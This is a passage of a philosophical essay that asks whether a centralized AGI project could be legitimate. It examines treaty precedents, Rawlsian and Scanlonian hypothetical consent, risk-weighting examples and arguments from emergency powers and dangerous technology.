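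Morally, the question is less simple. No country has a general right to buy another country's products, so a refusal to sell can be merely a refusal. But besides withholding the project's AI, the Intelsat-style plan would use trade penalties to stop other countries from making their own. It is as if Simmons's gardening company offered you a contract after buying every mower in town, and cut off anyone who mowed their own lawn. Your signature would show that you preferred the contract to an overgrown garden, but the company would have played a large part in leaving you with that choice. And if AGI eventually produced almost everything, a ban on AI-related trade would ban nearly all trade.

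Even the founders would sign under some pressure. MacAskill explains that the other eight founders have reason to join because an American project could otherwise shut them out and, at worst, totally disempower them. But they have bargaining power that Malawi lacks, since the Netherlands could threaten to withhold the machines that make advanced chips and Japan could restrict other supplies.

Trade penalties do not always invalidate consent, though. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, barred its members from trading those chemicals with countries that stayed out. Every country eventually joined, and few people regard the result as an imposition. The members had accepted the same ban on the chemicals. Poorer countries got extra time to comply and money from a fund that they governed jointly with richer ones. An AI agreement with those features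 could pressure reluctant governments and still have a fair claim to their consent. The Intelsat-style plan includes the money but not the common ban, because its members would build the systems they forbid to others.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and limits on non-signatories

The closest precedent for this inequality is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968. It let the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) keep their weapons. Every other country that signed gave up the right to acquire them. In return, those countries got access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate in good faith toward disarmament.

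Supporters of central control can fairly point out that about 190 countries have accepted this bargain, and that far fewer have nuclear weapons today than experts feared in the 1960s. Many governments evidently preferred an unequal treaty to a world in which their neighbours had the bomb. But more than half a century later the nuclear powers still have their weapons, and non-nuclear states complain at almost every treaty review that those powers have done little to keep their promise to disarm. India never signed the treaty, and one of its senior officials called the arrangement nuclear apartheid. A country deciding whether to trust an AGI project's promises has good reason to study this record.

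The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also left its members some power that an AGI project might take away. Any state can withdraw on three months' notice, as North Korea said it was doing in 2003. Despite their arsenals, the nuclear powers have never been able to govern the states that renounced nuclear weapons.

A treaty normally creates no duties for a country that has not agreed to it. India broke no promise when it tested a bomb in 1974, although other countries responded by restricting nuclear exports. Some proposed AI treaties would go further. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, whose members could act against any state that appeared to be building superintelligence, even one that had not signed. They would normally start with measures such as sanctions, but could use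 sabotage or military force if those failed.

That threat is harsher than any in the Intelsat-style plan, but it is easier to justify to the countries it threatens because the coalition would forbid superintelligence to its own members as well. Outsiders would not be submitting to a power that the enforcers kept for themselves. However, the two leading countries would still dominate enforcement, and smaller states might reasonably doubt that either would ever bomb the other's data centres.

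### Nuclear tests and geoengineering

People who lived near nuclear test sites have borne risks for other people's security. In 1946 an American officer asked the 167 inhabitants of Bikini Atoll, in the Marshall Islands, to leave "for the good of mankind and to end all world wars". They agreed, but the US government had already chosen their home as a test site. The United States exploded 67 nuclear devices in the islands by 1958. For most of that time it was also the trustee responsible to the United Nations for the islanders' welfare. After a test in 1954 spread fallout over inhabited atolls, Marshallese leaders petitioned the UN to stop the explosions, but the tests continued for four more years. A tribunal later awarded more than $2 billion in compensation but had far too little money to pay it.

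The Marshallese had no government of their own that could object, but Australia and New Zealand did, and in 1973 they took France to the International Court of Justice over its atmospheric tests in the South Pacific. France maintained that the fallout was too slight to be dangerous. Part of Australia's case was that France had violated Australia's right to decide for itself whether to expose its people to radiation from artificial sources. This argument is close to a legal version of the legitimacy objection, because it did not depend on France's safety estimates being wrong.

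The court told France to avoid tests that dropped fallout on Australian territory while the case continued. France, which denied that the court had jurisdiction, tested anyway. It then announced that it would move its tests underground, and in 1974 the judges decided by nine votes to six that there was nothing left to rule on, so they never decided whether Australia had the right it claimed. The case therefore gives excluded nations a well-developed argument but no ruling in their favour. It also suggests that a powerful state may ignore a court's order until it has its own reasons to comply.

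Geoengineering resembles central control of AI more closely because its sponsors may sincerely want to protect everyone. Fung and Gray take an example from Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*, in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulfur into the atmosphere to cool the planet. Some regions get a milder climate, others get worse storms, and one country sends soldiers to stop him. They ask whether people abroad should have a say even if the United States were well governed and its citizens fully supported the scheme. The all-affected principle implies that they should, because the scheme would affect them whether or not Americans approved of it.

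The philosopher Patrick Taylor Smith has argued that solar geoengineering by a single state threatens to let that state dominate everyone else. Even if it set the global temperature wisely, it would have discretion over everybody's basic living conditions. Other countries would also come to depend on the cooling. If it stopped suddenly after many years, the planet would warm very fast, so they could not safely force the state to stop. Countries that had rebuilt their hospitals, power grids and armies around an AGI project's systems might be in the same position.

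### Safety, self-defence and the duty to regulate

Supporters of a centralized project can reply that it benefits outsiders too. A misaligned AGI would harm Kenyans as well, so if the planner is right that the project would halve the risk of takeover, Kenyans' risk would fall from 20% to 10% without their paying for it. This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks the project would only harm foreigners.

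The trade may be worse for people in other countries than for citizens at home. The planner counted the risk of entrenched autocracy but left out the possibility that the project stays democratic at home and dictates to everyone else. Suppose the chance of that is 5 percent without the project and 15 percent with it. For a citizen of the sponsoring country, the total risk of catastrophe still falls from 25 to 22 percent. For a Kenyan, who also faces the risk of being dictated to, the total rises from 30 to 37 percent. These numbers are invented and are not evidence about real projects, but they show how the same plan could make its sponsors safer and outsiders less safe.

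Another reply is that states may defend themselves against grave dangers from abroad. If a reckless government were about to build an AI that could kill everyone, its neighbours would hardly need its permission to stop it. Valentini makes a similar point about coercion in general, arguing that people may keep an intruder out of their apartment without giving him a vote.

The law of self-defence is much narrower than this. The UN Charter allows force in response to an armed attack, and lawyers disagree about how far a state may anticipate one. When Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981 to prevent Iraq from building nuclear weapons, the Security Council condemned the raid unanimously. Training a dangerous AI might justify a wider exception, because its victims could not respond afterwards. Even then, the exception would only permit states to stop dangerous projects, not to build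 the same technology themselves and keep control of it.

Excluded nations could also claim the exception for themselves. If an AGI monopoly would leave them permanently at another government's mercy, they too face a grave danger from abroad. Forethought warns that the prospect of a project becoming a world government makes outsiders more likely to take drastic action, such as stealing model weights, cutting corners on safety or launching military strikes. Apart from fairness, the project therefore has a practical reason to offer these nations benefits and credible assurances, since frightening them into a race would undo much of the safety that was supposed to justify it.

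The last reply is that international law already requires states to regulate AI's risk of causing human extinction. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue this in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*. They rely on states' duty to protect the right to life and on the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for delay when the harm could be serious and irreversible. If they are right, a government that let its companies race toward AGI would be breaching a legal duty, and foreign objections to regulation itself would carry little weight.

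Their argument goes beyond settled law. They acknowledge that lawyers still dispute the exact content of the precautionary principle and that no legal framework exists for this threat. Even if courts accepted the duty, a state could fulfil it through gatekeeping regulation at home and agreements with other states, without creating a single project. Precaution also applies to the project itself, since permanent domination by a foreign power would be serious and irreversible too.

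### What excluded governments have asked for

None of this shows what excluded nations want, but their governments have spoken publicly about AI governance. In July 2025 the leaders of the BRICS group, which includes Brazil, India, China and South Africa, called for the United Nations to be at the centre of AI governance. Later that month China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organization for AI cooperation and warned that the technology could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. In August the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue on governing it, open to all member states. India emphasized AI's impact and the distribution of its benefits among nations when it hosted the international AI summit in February 2026, according to *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026).

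These statements mix demands for a share of the benefits with demands for a say. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) treats the two as separate parts of a democratic standard, one concerned with the outcomes of decisions and the other with access to them. The Intelsat-style plan partly meets the demand for benefits by offering cheap AI and a share of profits. It does much less to meet the demand for a say, because countries that cannot afford to buy into the project would have no influence over it.

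The governments' statements also have limits as evidence. China has a powerful AI industry and an obvious interest in preventing an American-led monopoly. Several of the other governments mainly fear being left behind, so they might object to strict safety limits as strongly as to foreign control. The statements were about AI governance in general, so they do not show how many governments would accept a higher risk of domination in return for a lower risk of takeover. *Architecture Without an Architect* notes that the vast majority of states are not directly involved in much of the international discussion, so most have had little opportunity to answer that question.

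## The reply that everyone would have agreed

Supporters of a centralized project can reply to both citizens and foreigners, without organizing a vote, that the project is legitimate if everyone would accept it on reflection, or if nobody could reasonably refuse it. The best-known versions of this appeal to hypothetical consent come from two American philosophers, John Rawls and T. M. Scanlon. Rawls asked what people would choose if they did not know who they were, and Scanlon asked what they could reasonably reject with that knowledge.

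### Rawls's original position

In Rawls's *original position*, people choose principles of justice for their society from behind a *veil of ignorance*. They know general facts about politics, economics and psychology, but not their own wealth, talents, religion or generation. Each tries to get the best deal for themselves, but nobody can rig the principles in their own favour. For example, a rich man who doesn't know he is rich has no reason to hold out for low taxes on the rich. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, Rawls differed from earlier writers in presenting the impartial point of view as a general agreement rather than as one person's judgment.

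Rawls thought these people would choose two principles. One gives everyone the same basic liberties, including equal rights to vote and hold office. The other requires fair equality of opportunity and allows inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off. So the original position, as Rawls described it, supports democracy.

Porter and Gibbons use Rawls's own assumptions to argue against this guarantee of democracy. Rawls wanted the parties to choose principles that they would want every earlier generation to have followed, and no generation would want its ancestors to have followed principles that made extinction more likely. The parties would worry about such risks even if they cared only about their own generation, since the philosopher Toby Ord puts the total risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at about one in six. Rawls also accepted that meeting people's basic needs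 comes before the liberties, because people need to be alive and fed to use a right to vote.

The parties would also know some discouraging facts about democracy. Voters have little incentive to learn about politics or think about it rationally, because a single vote almost never changes the result, and a voter who moderates their views may lose friends. Politicians who want to be re-elected prefer policies that bring benefits before the next election. Democracies therefore tend to neglect existential risks, most of which are technical, distant or individually unlikely.

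Porter and Gibbons compare the parties to a man betting on several horse races who sees one horse hobble past with three legs in casts. He knows little about the other horses, which might be in even worse shape, but he has reason to doubt that this one will win every race. Similarly, the parties cannot be sure that any other system is safer than democracy, but they have reason not to exclude all alternatives in advance. Porter and Gibbons therefore favour *political experimentalism*, which would let societies try some non-democratic systems, such as giving well-informed voters more influence or choosing legislators by lottery.

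### Why the argument gives the planner little help

This conclusion is weaker than a supporter of centralization needs. Porter and Gibbons do not claim to know which system minimizes existential risk, and they allow that it might be democracy. They also say the parties' reason to drop the guarantee may not be decisive. Rawls's most important argument for equal political liberty was that it supports citizens' self-respect, and Porter and Gibbons do not try to weigh self-respect against safety.

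They would accept only systems that meet all of Rawls's other requirements, such as freedom of conscience and fair equality of opportunity. They explicitly exclude what Rawls called "autocratic and arbitrary forms of government". An unelected board that ran an AI project and respected every other liberty might pass this test, but the autocracy in the planner's table would not.

Their definition of existential catastrophe is a bigger problem for the planner. It covers anything that would permanently destroy people's ability to develop a sense of justice and pursue their own idea of a good life. Extinction would do this, but so would universal oppression from which humanity could never recover. If an entrenched autocracy were worldwide and permanent, the parties would put it in the same category as an AI takeover. They would then consider the project's effect on the total risk, which it lowers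 by 3 percentage points, and not just the 10-point reduction in the risk of takeover. If the planner had underestimated the project's risk of autocracy by 4 points, the project would raise the total risk, and the same fear of existential catastrophe would lead the parties to reject it.

The veil of ignorance also excludes some of the planner's evidence, because the parties may use only general facts that are well established and uncontroversial. Porter and Gibbons think the dangers of nuclear war, asteroids and engineered pandemics meet this standard, but they describe the status of misaligned AI as still open to debate. Their own argument doesn't depend on AI risk, but the argument for a centralized AI project does, so the planner cannot assume that everyone in the original position would accept a 20 percent estimate.

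Experiments are useful only if people can compare the results and abandon the failures. If one country chose its legislators by lottery and governed itself badly, it could go back to elections, and other countries would learn from its mistake. If a single project controlled the world's most powerful AI, people would have no other project to compare it with, and its failure might be permanent.

### Scanlon's test of reasonable rejection

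Under Scanlon's theory, *contractualism*, an act is wrong if it would violate principles that no one could reasonably reject as a basis for "informed, unforced, general agreement" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Contractualism*). The theory has no veil of ignorance, so people know their own circumstances. They consider other people's interests because they want to be able to justify themselves to those people.

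Each person can object only on their own behalf, and small complaints do not add up to a large one. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer, 2021) repeats Scanlon's example of Jones, a worker suffering extremely painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room. The only way to save him is to interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Millions of viewers will be upset, but none has a complaint nearly as serious as his, so the station should stop the broadcast. So a government could not defend a centralized project just by pointing out that far more people would gain from it than lose.

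But an objection has to be reasonable. Suikkanen (2019), in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, quotes Scanlon's rule that people cannot reasonably reject a principle for burdening them if every alternative would burden others much more. If Jones had only a mild itch and stopping the broadcast would kill a viewer, he would have to put up with the itch.

### Judging by prospects or by outcomes

The burdens of an AI project are uncertain, and contractualists disagree about how to deal with uncertainty. On the *ex ante* view, people's objections to a policy depend on their prospects before the outcome is known. On the *ex post* view, they depend on how the policy turns out.

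The two views give different answers in a case from Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*. A virus will kill a million children unless the government gives all of them one of two vaccines. The first is certain to save every child but will permanently paralyse one of the child's legs. The second gives each child a 99.9 percent chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1 percent chance of dying. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, supplies some numbers. If a healthy life has a value of 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the first vaccine is worth 8 to each child and the second is worth

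0.999 × 10 + 0.001 × 0 = 9.99

Frick takes the ex ante view and chooses the second vaccine, because it gives every child better prospects. The government could tell even the parents of a child who died that it had done what was best for that child, given what anyone knew. On the ex post view, the government has to choose the first vaccine. About 1,000 children will die if it chooses the second, and each will have a much stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg.

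The main objection to the ex post view is that it forbids too much. Nearly every large public project kills somebody eventually, and on this view that person's complaint outweighs everyone else's convenience, which brings back the paralysis problem. Scanlon defended the ex post view in 1998 but has since moved to the ex ante one.

The ex ante view has the opposite fault, since it permits sacrificing people as long as nobody knows who they will be. Scanlon's example was a rule for forcing a few randomly chosen people to undergo painful, dangerous medical experiments. If the research were valuable enough, the rule would improve everyone's prospects, but hardly anyone would call it acceptable.

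Rüger makes the same point with a villain who has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes. The villain will either shoot one particular hostage dead or injure the other 25, lowering the value of each of their lives from 10 to 9.5. If everyone can see who would be shot, contractualists agree that we should save her. But if the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being the one who would die, and the expected losses for each of them are

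if the villain kills one: 1/26 × 10 ≈ 0.38

if the villain injures 25: 25/26 × 0.5 ≈ 0.48

On Frick's view we should now let the villain kill her. Rüger cannot see why it should matter whether the glass is transparent.

*Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) adds that a fully ex ante theory may be hard to distinguish from ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which contractualists wanted to avoid. Suikkanen proposes a compromise that judges policies by their outcomes but counts living under a risk as a burden. People who escaped both catastrophes could then still complain about the danger they had lived with, whether they had spent decades under a centralized project or had lived under competing AI companies.

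### Two citizens in the planner's example

The planner's example shows how a policy can look acceptable to most people but not to everyone. Suppose most citizens think autocracy would be half as bad as takeover, because they would probably survive it and might live fairly normal lives. A member of a small religious group that previous governments have persecuted thinks autocracy would be 1.5 times as bad as takeover. Each can combine the two risks into a single number by multiplying the risk of autocracy by 0.5 or 1.5, respectively, and adding the risk of takeover.

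| | Without the project | With the project | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority citizen (autocracy half as bad) | 20 + 0.5 × 5 = 22.5 | 10 + 0.5 × 12 = 16 | −6.5 |
| Minority citizen (autocracy 1.5 times as bad) | 20 + 1.5 × 5 = 27.5 | 10 + 1.5 × 12 = 28 | +0.5 |

The majority citizen has every reason to accept the project, but the minority citizen has a reason to object even though she agrees with all of the planner's probability estimates.

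It is less clear that her objection is reasonable in Scanlon's sense. If a complaint is as strong as the loss behind it, hers is worth half a point, while each majority citizen would lose 6.5 points if the project were stopped. Her case is better if contractualists look at how badly off each policy leaves people. She faces the largest weighted risk either way, and the project would increase it to protect people who were already safer than she was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that contractualists can count objections unrelated to well-being. For example, someone may reject a rule that distributes burdens by race because it fails to respect them as a person, even if a lottery would impose burdens of the same size. The minority citizen could argue that a government shows her group little respect if it knowingly leaves them in the most danger.

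Her objection no longer depends on these arguments if she rates autocracy 2.4 times as bad as takeover, perhaps because she expects torture and not just a quick death. Her weighted risk then rises by 6.8 points, from 32 to 38.8. This loss is larger than any majority citizen's gain, and on Scanlon's view the number of majority citizens would not matter. People in excluded nations could have a similar complaint. The Kenyan's total risk rose by 7 points, from 30 to 37 percent, once the planner counted the chance of foreign domination.

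Scanlon does not let people reject a principle because of an unusual personal preference. Their objection must rest on what anyone in their position would have reason to want. This might rule out the objection of someone who would rather see humanity die out than live under any dictator, but it does not rule out the minority citizen's objection, since anyone in her place would fear persecution.

The encyclopedia tests the ex ante view with a harder case, an Amish farmer named Jeb. Jeb lives under a flight path and may be killed by falling debris, but he rejects modern life and gets no benefit from air travel. One reply is that he still benefits from living in a society where people are free to pursue their own goals, even if they impose small risks on one another. That reply would do little to justify the risk to the minority citizen, because her risk is not small and could leave her in a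 society where she has no such freedom.

### When nobody knows who the victims would be

The minority citizen knows that an autocrat would probably persecute her. Suppose instead that an autocrat would persecute some 5 percent of the population but nobody could tell in advance which 5 percent. Autocracy would be 1.5 times as bad as takeover for them and half as bad for everyone else, so on average its weight is

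0.05 × 1.5 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.55

Everyone's weighted risk would then fall from 22.75 to 16.6, and on the ex ante view nobody could reasonably reject the project.

The ex post answer depends on how one treats an outcome that may never happen. In Frick's example some children are practically certain to die, whereas the planner's project has a 78 percent chance of avoiding both catastrophes. Steuwer argues that a workable ex post view has to discount the complaint of whoever ends up worst off by the chance that anyone is harmed. After this discount, a future victim of persecution has the same complaint as the minority citizen, a rise in weighted risk from 27.5 to 28, even though nobody yet knows who the victim will be.

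Steuwer defends an ex ante view on which it matters whether the victims' identity is already settled. In one of his cases, a government can release a hazardous dust cloud over California that will kill the one resident with a certain genetic predisposition. Steuwer thinks this person has the full complaint of someone facing certain death, because the victim is already determined, even though nobody knows who it is. If a random device would pick the victim later, each resident would have only a tiny complaint. On his view, if the people most likely to seize control of an AI project already hated a particular group, members of that group could object as strongly as if their identities were known.

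### Attitudes to risk

These calculations assume that people care only about average results, which is often untrue. People who insure their houses usually pay more than their expected losses because they want to avoid ruin.

In the planner's example, such caution matters only for people who think autocracy is worse than takeover. For people who think takeover is worse, the project lowers both the chance of the worst outcome and the overall chance of catastrophe, so cautious people and gamblers alike should want it. For people who think autocracy is worse, the overall chance of catastrophe still falls, but the chance of the worst outcome more than doubles. Someone who rates autocracy 1.2 times as bad as takeover has a weighted risk of 26 without the project and 24.4 with it, but she could still sensibly refuse it if she is cautious.

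Rawls's parties are extremely cautious, and they choose the two principles by comparing the worst position each option could leave them in. They can't use this rule to decide the planner's example, because both catastrophes are possible with or without the project. The economist John Harsanyi thought people behind a veil of ignorance would instead maximize average well-being, in which case they would accept the project if the persecuted group was small enough. What everyone would agree to therefore depends partly on how cautious a philosopher assumes people behind the veil would be.

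### Dworkin on contracts that nobody made

Critics had already complained that only cautious people would choose as Rawls's parties do. In *The Original Position* (1973), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin set that complaint aside and asked why it should matter what imaginary people would choose. If someone signs a contract, the signature is a reason to hold them to it, even if they misjudged their own interests. Dworkin wrote that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all", so it provides no such reason.

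Dworkin imagines two people who discover in the middle of a poker hand that the deck is one card short. One wants to throw in the hand, but the other is about to win and refuses. The first player might say that the second would have agreed, before the game, to throw in the hand in such a case. Dworkin thinks this is just a way of saying that throwing in the hand is fair. If the second player could show that it wasn't fair, his imaginary agreement would not oblige him to accept it.

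It is even less reasonable to hold people to what they would have agreed to when they knew less. Suppose a man would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, but on Tuesday he learns that it is valuable. No court should make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday. The minority citizen could make a similar objection. Behind a veil of ignorance she might have accepted the project, because she would probably have turned out to be in the majority. But the government would be imposing it on her now, when she knows she is in the minority.

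Dworkin accepts that hypothetical consent helps to justify giving a transfusion to a man found unconscious and bleeding, if the doctor has every reason to think he would agree to it. But the doctor relies on what this particular patient would want at that moment, and cannot ask him. A government can ask its citizens about an AI project, and it already knows that some would say no.

Rawls argued that an imaginary agreement should interest us because we already accept the conditions of the original position, or could come to accept them after reflection. For example, most people agree that nobody should be able to tailor the rules of society to their own advantage, and the veil of ignorance is a vivid way of applying that belief. This is a good defence of the original position as a method of working out what is fair, but it does not turn the result into an actual agreement.

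Stark (2000), in *Hypothetical Consent and Justification*, also defends hypothetical consent but gives it a limited role. She argues that principles can be just because idealized people would choose them by a fair procedure, so their choice does more than illustrate a conclusion reached another way. But their choice does not entitle the state to enforce those principles. Simmons's gardening company, for instance, could not make you pay its bill by pointing out that you would have agreed to the price. "Only actual consent sanctions coercion," she writes. Stark calls the principles legitimate, but she means roughly what Simmons meant by "justified", since she treats the right to coerce as a further question.

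On this account, a successful argument from the original position would justify the planner's project but not give the planner the right to impose it. Stark's standard is as demanding as Simmons's, but her distinction still holds if a fair vote can replace individual consent, because an imaginary vote, like an imaginary contract, does not authorize a government.

### When refusing does not count

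Estlund (2005), in *Political Authority and the Tyranny of Non-Consent*, suggests a way to get from hypothetical consent to real authority. Everyone accepts that consent is sometimes void, for instance when someone gives it at gunpoint. Estlund proposes that a refusal can also be void if it was wrong to refuse. The person is then under authority just as if they had agreed. He calls this *normative consent*.

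Estlund's example is a flight attendant who is trying to help the injured after a plane crash and tells a passenger named Joe to do as she says. Joe would be wrong to refuse, and Estlund thinks that refusing would not free him from her authority, because otherwise he could escape it just by being despicable. Her instructions are more than advice, so if she tells Joe to fetch bandages and he correctly thinks that finding water is more urgent, he should normally still fetch the bandages.

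If refusing a centralized project would be wrong, the planner could treat every refusal as void, including those of foreigners. This is the only version of the reply that, if sound, would make the project legitimate, because it would establish a right to decide as well as a good reason for the decision.

Estlund admits that some refusals keep their force even when they are wrong. If someone wrongly refuses to let another person touch them, the other person normally still may not touch them. A centralized project would need authority to tell other developers to stop, which resembles the flight attendant's authority over Joe. It would also need permission to expose everyone to a higher risk of autocracy, which is more like doing something to a person against their will. Even if a wrongful refusal is void in the first case, it may not be in the second. Edmundson (2011) goes further in *Consent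 & Its Cousins*, arguing that normative consent lacks too many of the virtues of real consent to support political obligation at all.

The planner would also have to show that refusing the project is wrong. Joe can see the injured people in front of him, the flight attendant has the relevant training, and he gives up very little by obeying her for an hour. The minority citizen would accept a higher weighted risk for herself, perhaps for the rest of her life. Even a majority citizen could reasonably doubt the planner's figures, and Estlund himself insists that being an expert does not make someone the boss. Refusing one remedy is also not wrong if another might work about as well with less danger.

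An AI company that refuses to let a public agency test a system that might kill people is much more like Joe. It already has a duty not to endanger others, the test would be a fairly small burden, and it has no good reason to want the danger hidden. Normative consent could therefore give some legitimacy to gatekeeping regulation that companies had never agreed to, even if it gave none to a centralized project.

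## The reply that an emergency changes what is legitimate

Some dangers leave a government no time to seek consent. If a fire is spreading through a town, officials may tear down a house to stop it, even if the owner has done nothing wrong and objects. Supporters of a centralized project can argue that dangerous AI puts governments in the same position. They would then not need to appeal to imaginary agreements, because an emergency would give a government rights it does not normally have.

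### Locke's prerogative

The house is Locke's example. In the *Second Treatise of Government* he argues that laws cannot provide for every accident, and that legislatures are too large to act quickly and are not always in session. The executive therefore needs some freedom to act for the public good where no law applies, and sometimes against the law. Locke calls this freedom *prerogative*, "the power of doing public good without a rule". He bases it on the duty to preserve people's lives, which he also gives legislatures.

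This suits the planner because the executive needs no vote beforehand, and Locke says people rarely object to prerogative while a ruler uses it for their benefit.

But Locke describes the executive as filling in until the legislature can conveniently meet. Prerogative might cover an order to shut down a dangerous AI system tonight, but it is poorly suited to a project that takes years. The people can also narrow prerogative by law whenever they find rulers misusing it. A ruler who loses some of it this way has no grounds for complaint, because the people never gave him a right to harm them.

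Locke also repeats a saying that the reigns of good princes have been the most dangerous to their people's liberties. People let a wise ruler break the rules, and worse successors then cite his actions as precedent. Similarly, if the first director of an AI project used emergency powers impeccably, that could make it easier for a much worse director to claim them.

If the people and their ruler disagree about whether he has abused his prerogative, Locke thinks there may be no judge on earth who can settle it. The people can only "appeal to heaven", which in practice means resisting by force. Locke expects prudent rulers to avoid provoking this. The threat of revolt would restrain a government much less if its AI systems could replace its soldiers.

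### Walzer's supreme emergency

Tearing down a house is a fairly small wrong, and the town can pay the owner afterwards. The political philosopher Michael Walzer asked whether an emergency could also permit a wrong as grave as killing innocent people. His main example in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) is the British bombing of German cities early in the Second World War, when Britain had few other ways to attack Germany. Deliberately killing civilians breaks perhaps the most firmly established rule of war, but Walzer argued, with some hesitation, that the bombing was permissible while a Nazi victory was a real prospect.

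Walzer called such a situation a *supreme emergency*. The danger has to be imminent, unusual and horrifying, and it has to threaten the survival of a whole community. The permission lasts only as long as the danger. He condemned most of the bombing because it took place after Germany was no longer likely to win.

An AI takeover would easily be horrifying enough, but it is harder to show that one is imminent. If Christiano was right to warn of a meaningful risk within six to twelve months, the danger was about as imminent as an invasion. A 20 percent risk spread over several decades would not be imminent.

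Walzer thinks that people keep their rights even in a genuine supreme emergency. Leaders who override those rights are guilty of doing so, even if they had no acceptable alternative. A leader might therefore be right to create a centralized project and still wrong the people it endangers. Walzer's argument also doesn't show that those people have a duty to obey the project, so it doesn't establish legitimacy in Simmons's sense.

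In *Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"*, Jeremy Waldron also asks whether a country's enemies could equally invoke the idea. If they could, an American government that centralized AI on these grounds could hardly object when China did the same. Two emergency projects racing each other might be more dangerous than the companies they replaced.

### Mittiga on safety and legitimacy

The political theorist Ross Mittiga argues that an emergency can make authoritarian power legitimate and not merely excusable, which is closer to what the planner needs. He uses "authoritarian" to mean government that restricts rights, bypasses democracy and concentrates power in the executive. *Political Legitimacy, Authoritarianism, and Climate Change* (Mittiga 2021) is about global warming, but its argument does not depend on the source of the danger.

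He distinguishes two levels of legitimacy. A government has *foundational legitimacy* if it can keep its citizens safe, now and in the future. It has *contingent legitimacy* if it uses its power in ways that are acceptable to the people subject to it. The second kind is contingent because ideas of what is acceptable change. In the seventeenth century Robert Filmer thought that rulers had to trace their ancestry back to Adam, whereas most people in today's democracies expect elections and individual rights. But every society needs its government to keep it safe.

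In normal times a government can provide both safety and democratic rights. When they conflict, Mittiga puts safety first, because people must be alive to live well and a collapsed society cannot hold elections. He points out that democracies already act this way. Abraham Lincoln suspended habeas corpus, the right to have a court review one's detention, during the American Civil War. During the COVID-19 pandemic, democratic governments postponed elections and confined people to their homes, often without losing their basic legitimacy.

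The argument can also be used against governments that do nothing. Mittiga holds that a government that fails to take adequate action on climate change is illegitimate, however democratic it is. If the same is true of AI, a government that let its companies race toward a 20 percent risk of AI takeover could not defend its legitimacy by saying it had respected everyone's rights.

Mittiga suggests three conditions for emergency powers, adapted from writing on just war and political violence.

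- **Necessity:** no other viable option could deal with the crisis at the speed or scale required.
- **Success:** the powers have a reasonable chance of overcoming the crisis.
- **Proportionality:** the government uses them only as far as the crisis requires, and only in the areas of life that are relevant to it.

He also accepts time limits. In the Roman Republic, for example, the Senate regularly reviewed a dictator's powers and decided whether to renew them.

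Mittiga presents this as a warning that people who want to avoid legitimizing authoritarian power should prevent the emergencies that only such power can resolve. He denies that good climate policy could by itself legitimize a fully authoritarian regime such as China's, as long as liberal democracy can survive in at least some areas of political life. He allows that this might change if preventing collapse required abandoning liberal democracy altogether.

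### Bostrom and Huemer on dangerous technology

Climate change threatens people through the combined effect of billions of ordinary activities. Other writers have made similar arguments about inventions that a few people could use to destroy everyone.

The "freedom tag" that alarmed Cremer and Kemp comes from Nick Bostrom's paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Bostrom compares technological progress to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or a mixture of good and bad. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nuclear weapons might have been one if people could have made them with a battery and a few common materials. Bostrom hypothesizes that continued progress will eventually make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless humanity develops much stronger policing and global government.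 He counts as devastation anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's people, or a halving of the world economy for more than a decade. He says the hypothesis gives people a reason to favour universal surveillance, but other reasons might outweigh it, and he does not recommend such surveillance all things considered.

Michael Huemer (2020), in *The Case for Tyranny*, reaches a similar conclusion reluctantly. He is a libertarian philosopher, and he offers the argument as the hardest one for libertarians to answer. If humanity lasts another million years with 8 billion people alive at a time and an average life of 80 years, the number of future lives is

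8 billion × 1,000,000 ÷ 80 = 100 trillion

so even a one-in-a-million chance of extinction costs 100 million lives on average. Huemer then argues that technology keeps becoming more powerful and cheaper to use, and that nearly anything that can do great good can also do great harm. If this continues, one person will eventually be able to destroy everything. Someone will then do it, because people are so diverse. If only one person in a billion wanted to, there would be eight of them.

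Huemer considers two milder remedies. Governments could tightly control only the most dangerous technologies, as they have done with nuclear weapons, but they may not be able to identify them all in advance. They could also build defences, but destroying things is usually cheaper than protecting them. He recalls US defense secretary Robert McNamara telling the Soviets that if they built a missile shield, the United States would build more missiles. That leaves constant monitoring of everyone, especially government officials. Huemer ends by asking readers for a better idea. When one objected that states had destroyed whole peoples, he agreed, but replied that this does not help us stop a dangerous individual.

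The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok has criticized Bostrom's version on two grounds. One is that technologies can also be antidotes to each other. Better vaccines protect people from engineered viruses, for instance, as surveillance of laboratories might. Tabarrok concludes that fast progress on many fronts can be safer than slow progress, because it makes an antidote more likely to arrive in time. Suppose an urn holds ten balls, of which one is black and one is its antidote. If people draw one ball at a time, the antidote has a 50 percent chance of coming first. If they draw two at a time, there is a 1 in 9 chance that both come out together, so the chance that the antidote arrives in time is

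1/9 + 1/2 × 8/9 = 5/9 ≈ 56 percent

This is an improvement, but it assumes that every black ball has an antidote and that an antidote drawn at the same moment works immediately. Neither assumption is safe for a misaligned AGI, which might prevent anyone from developing a remedy.

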